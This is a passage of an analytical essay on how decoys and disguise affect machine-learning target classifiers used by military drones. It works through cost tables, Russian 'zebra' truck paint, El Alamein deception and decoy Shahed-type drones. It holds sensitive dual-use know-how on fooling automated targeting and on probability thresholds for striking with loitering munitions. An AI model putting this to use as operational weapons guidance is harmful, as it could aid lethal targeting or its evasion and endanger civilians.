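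A limited search found no public experiment in which a team redesigned physical decoys against a trained vehicle classifier, retrained it and repeated the process. Flare testing is a useful model for such an experiment. White describes tests in which real missile seekers view flares from a van or an aircraft instead of being launched. For missiles that can reject flares, the testers ask why the seeker followed or ignored the flare, including whether its rejection system triggered. A decoy trial that recorded only whether the classifier accepted each decoy would not show that it had rejected them all because of one seam.

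### Is it enough to make decoys more expensive?

A classifier can lose every round of this race and still be worth having. Suppose an enemy has $600,000 to spend on decoys, and that a drone meets each one once:

| Situation | Decoys | Share accepted | False targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on decoys, $600 decoys | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Training on decoys, same $600 decoys | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
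| Training on decoys, redesigned $6,000 decoys | 100 | 80% | 80 |

The redesigned decoy fools the classifier four times out of five, but it produces only 80 false targets instead of 900 because the enemy can afford far fewer decoys. The enemy still gains from the redesign, since there would be only 50 false targets without it. The training would look like a failure if it were judged only by the classifier's error rate on the latest decoy.

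The benefit of retraining depends on which cue the enemy has to fake. If new paint at $50 per decoy restores the 90 percent acceptance rate, the same budget still buys 923 decoys, which produce about 831 false targets. The developers would then have paid for data collection, labelling and retraining to remove fewer than 70 of the original 900 false targets.

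## Can real equipment pass as a decoy or as clutter?

Yes, and training a classifier to reject decoys gives the enemy a reason to make real vehicles look fake, since the software will ignore anything it labels "decoy". An army can make a vehicle resemble a decoy the classifier already knows, make it look unlike anything in the training data, or hide it among more fakes than anyone has time to check. Snow, damage and ordinary camouflage may unintentionally have a similar effect.

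### What disguise does to the list of suspected decoys

Suppose an area contains 100 real vehicles and 100 decoys, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the decoys and 5 percent of the real vehicles as "decoy". The enemy then disguises 40 of the real vehicles so well that the classifier flags them as often as actual decoys:

| | No disguise | 40 vehicles disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys flagged | 90 | 90 |
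| Real vehicles flagged | 5 | 39 |
| Share of flagged objects that are real | 5% | 30% |
| Share of unflagged objects that are real | 90% | 86% |

The 39 flagged vehicles consist of 36 of the 40 disguised ones and 3 of the other 60. The classifier now misses almost eight times as many real vehicles, but an operator who looks only at unflagged objects would hardly notice. The change is much easier to see among flagged objects, where the expected number of real vehicles in a random sample of 20 rises from about one to about six. Regular spot checks of flagged objects can therefore reveal, with little effort, that the enemy has started disguising equipment.

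Extra decoys make the disguised vehicles harder to find. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 400 means the operator has to check 399 flagged objects instead of 129 to find the same 39 vehicles. The share of flagged objects that are real falls from 30 percent to about 10 percent, which sounds better but only reflects the added decoys.

### Copying a known decoy

Suppose a real tank gets raw scores of 9 for "tank", 3 and 2 for two other vehicle types, and 1 for "not a target". Its crew covers it with the fabric used on a decoy in the training set, which lowers the tank score to 6 and raises the reject score to 7. Softmax then gives "not a target" 72 percent and "tank" 26 percent, so the software rejects the tank.

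The effect of a covering depends on what the classifier learned. If it memorised the decoy's surface, it may reject a real tank with the same surface. If it also uses the tracks, the engine's heat and the radar echo, the crew has more to hide. Developers can test this by putting a decoy's covering on a real vehicle and checking whether the classification changes.

Crews can easily hide some of the cues that are hard to fake on a decoy. For example, they can keep a real tank parked and let its engine cool. A classifier that requires positive evidence of a real vehicle is therefore harder to fool with a decoy, but easier for a real vehicle to evade.

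The British used this kind of deception against human observers before the Second Battle of El Alamein in 1942. According to History of War's *Operation Bertram*, they set up dummy gun batteries east of the Munassib Depression in Egypt on 15 October, and a few days later let the camouflage slip so the Germans could see the guns were fake. They then replaced the dummies with real guns, which stayed silent for a day before surprising an Axis tank attack.

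The story relies heavily on British accounts, including a memoir by Geoffrey Barkas, who directed the camouflage. A captured German general, Wilhelm von Thoma, confirmed that he had expected the main British attack in the south and had overestimated the number of armoured divisions. His account is good evidence that the wider deception worked, but it doesn't show what the Germans believed about these particular guns.

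The same operation disguised tanks as trucks. The British parked trucks openly for weeks in the area where the tanks would later assemble, so that the Germans would dismiss it as a quiet truck park. Tanks then replaced the trucks at night, under canvas covers shaped to look like trucks from the air. The British used 722 of these covers. A correct identification of the trucks, or of the dummy guns at Munassib, would have been out of date a day later.

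### Looking unlike anything in the training data

A classifier can also reject a real vehicle that doesn't resemble any decoy, if the vehicle gets a low score for every target class. Inkawhich found this problem in the radar classifier that used ships as outliers. The training images showed MSTAR vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal. At 15 degrees, the same types of vehicle mostly scored higher than types held out of training, but at 30 degrees they scored about as low.

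No threshold could separate the last two groups well, and Inkawhich concludes that users of this design must accept a trade-off. A threshold strict enough to reject the held-out types would also reject most of the real targets at 30 degrees, and loosening it to keep those targets would mean accepting many of the held-out types.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose scores average 0.80 for targets at a familiar angle, 0.55 for targets at a new angle and 0.50 for unseen types, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 0.15.

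| Threshold | Targets accepted, familiar angle | Targets accepted, new angle | Unseen types accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.42 | 99% | 80% | 69% |

With the lower threshold, the classifier keeps most of the targets at the new angle, but it also accepts more than two thirds of the unseen types.

Despite the low scores, the classifier still named 81 percent of vehicles correctly at 30 degrees in a test with four vehicle types and 25 training images of each. Software that rejects an object could therefore show the operator its best guess, such as "unknown, possibly a T-72", instead of only "not a target". Inkawhich warns that the trade-off may be worse with fewer training images.

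An enemy can't control the angle of every radar but can easily change how a vehicle looks. The camouflage test by Stein and colleagues gives some idea of the effect on ordinary photographs. Their detector, trained only on uncovered vehicles, scored about 11 mAP points lower on vehicles under multi-spectral covers, 26 points lower under netting and 33 under foliage. The comparison isn't exact, because the multi-spectral pictures showed only four types of vehicle, while the other two sets showed seven. Stein and colleagues think foliage and netting lowered the scores more because they break up the vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral covers mainly change its surface.

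The vehicles were close to the camera and usually still easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. It had no decoy class, so its scores don't show how many of these vehicles a decoy classifier would reject. Stein and colleagues didn't test mud, battle damage or added armour, which could matter just as much at the front.

Training on artificially camouflaged pictures recovered more than half of the loss under foliage and netting, without lowering the score on uncovered vehicles. But a classifier that learns to accept tanks under nets might also accept decoys, such as an empty frame under a net. The experiment didn't measure this, so it doesn't show whether the training avoids the trade-off.

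Russia seems to be painting trucks to make them look unfamiliar to classifiers. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* describes Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with white paint over a dark green base. Some have roughly straight stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like pattern, and the paint extends to the wheels and tyres. Todd Humphreys, a University of Texas researcher, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the classifier's training images.

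Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes missing from the training images would "certainly" affect a detector's performance. But he also gave a reason not to make the software too tolerant of unfamiliar appearances: developers who train it on military buses don't want it to detect school buses. Inkawhich found the same trade-off, though in De Cubber's example the vehicle missing from the training data may be carrying children.

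Russia may have tried something similar with aircraft. Pictures from 2023 showed valuable Russian planes with tyres on their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Like the comments on striped trucks, this is an expert's statement without a published error rate.

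### Hiding among fakes

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a critical study of the planned US missile defence, uses the term "anti-simulation" for disguising a real weapon as a decoy. The attacker can put the warhead inside something cheap to copy, such as a balloon, and release it along with many empty balloons, instead of building decoys that look like a bare warhead. It can also make every balloon slightly different, so that the defence can't find the warhead by looking for the odd one out.

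Some defences use "bulk filtering", quickly rejecting objects that don't look much like the expected warhead and examining only the rest in detail. Sessler and colleagues explain that such a filter may reject a disguised warhead before anyone takes a closer look. The attacker can also add a decoy that resembles a bare warhead to draw the defence's attention. A reject class has the same weakness if it removes objects before a person or another sensor can examine them.

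A defence that doesn't filter out any objects may run out of interceptors. In one of the study's examples, the attacker launches two warheads and 500 decoys against 250 interceptors. If the defence can't tell the objects apart, it has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of hitting each warhead and less than a 25 percent chance of hitting both, even if no interceptor misses.

The study has faced the objection that a country able to build a nuclear missile can't necessarily design and test such disguises. Conditions in space also favour the attacker more than conditions on the ground do. Without air resistance, an empty balloon follows the same path as one with a heavy warhead inside, whereas a tank disguised as an inflatable still leaves tank tracks when it moves.

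Russia has mixed real weapons with decoys in its drone attacks on Ukraine. *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, found that one Russian factory was building both armed drones and unarmed decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam. Radar couldn't distinguish the two. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude.

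An anonymous source familiar with the production said the factory made about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. The same source and a Ukrainian electronics expert, Serhii Beskrestnov, estimated that decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine. Even if the share were 80 percent, as in the factory's reported output, one drone in five would carry a warhead, and Ukraine couldn't safely ignore any of them.

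More training wouldn't solve this problem, because the radar doesn't record the difference between armed and unarmed drones. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots down drones told Associated Press that his unit finds out which kind it was only afterwards, since "everything is inside the drone". One type of unarmed drone also carried a live camera that helped Russia locate air defences, so defenders would be wrong to let it pass even if a classifier correctly recognised it as a decoy.

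### Is a disguise worth the trouble?

A disguise aimed at software probably won't protect equipment for long, because people can often see through it. Humphreys said that a human could easily recognise a striped truck, and the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield. White stripes might even make a dark green truck easier for those operators to notice.

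Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the stripes wouldn't stop his side's strikes in any way, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). A Ukrainian commander would probably say this whether or not it was true. But Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes a Russian military channel that also thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms, though it said only practice would show.

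Retraining can turn a disguise into a disadvantage. Military and civilian trucks share the roads that Ukraine's drones patrol, and civilian drivers have no reason to paint zebra stripes on their trucks. Once developers add striped trucks to the training set, the stripes become a strong sign that a truck is military, making it easier to identify than if its crew had left it green. Developers may not have to wait for thousands of real pictures of striped trucks if they can edit stripes onto existing truck pictures, as Stein and colleagues did with branches and nets.

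Some disguises also make the equipment less useful. A howitzer that passes as a dummy has to stay still and silent, and its first shot reveals that it is real. A crew that doesn't use the software may still attack a vehicle that looks like a poor decoy, and new operators may attack it for practice because they suspect it is a decoy.

These objections are stronger against a permanent disguise than against a brief one. The guns at Munassib had to look fake for only about a day. Paint is also cheap enough for an army to repaint its trucks even if each pattern works for only a few weeks.

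### When to look again and when to discard

A flag should normally lower an object's priority, so that the operator examines it later instead of never. Discarding it makes sense only when

p × V < c

where p is the chance that the flagged object is a real target, V is the value of finding that target, and c is the cost of another look.

In the earlier example, attacking a possible $1 million howitzer with a $35,000 Lancet was worth the cost if the chance that the howitzer was real exceeded 3.5 percent. In the example with no disguise, 5 percent of flagged objects are real, so by this measure discarding them all would already be a mistake. Another look usually costs much less than a Lancet, so the case for checking them is even stronger.

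The calculation applies only when the object is either a weapon or a decoy. If it could be a civilian vehicle, a small chance that it is military justifies another look but not an attack. A munition without an operator often can't look again, so flagging the object has the same effect as discarding it. Near civilians, missing a target is usually less harmful than attacking a civilian vehicle.

A second sensor can make it safer to discard objects, but only if the software combines the answers in the right way. If it discards an object whenever either sensor reports a decoy, the enemy has to fool only one of them. It is better to discard an object only when both sensors report a decoy, and to send disagreements to a person. Suppose each sensor flags 90 percent of decoys and 5 percent of ordinary real vehicles, and their errors are independent:

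| Object | Both report a target | They disagree | Both report a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary real vehicle | 90% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Decoy | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Real vehicle disguised from one sensor | 10% | 86% | 5% |

For 60 ordinary vehicles, 40 disguised ones and 100 decoys, the two sensors classify 58 objects differently, and about 40 of those are real. A reviewer therefore has far fewer objects to check than the 129 that one sensor flagged. Both sensors classify about 83 other objects as decoys, and only about 2 percent of those are real. That is below the 3.5 percent at which a Lancet would be worth using, although a cheap second look could still be worthwhile.

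Most of this benefit disappears if the disguise works against both sensors. About 29 percent of the objects that both report as decoys are then real, hardly better than with one sensor. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute, makes a similar point about the striped trucks, whose effect depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also hides heat or comes with thermal camouflage.

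A person can add evidence that neither sensor uses, such as where the object came from or whether anyone is supplying it with ammunition. If someone confirms that an object is fake, for instance by seeing it sag or collapse, the software can ignore it while a drone keeps it in view. The label should expire once the drone leaves, because the enemy may replace the dummy with a real gun.
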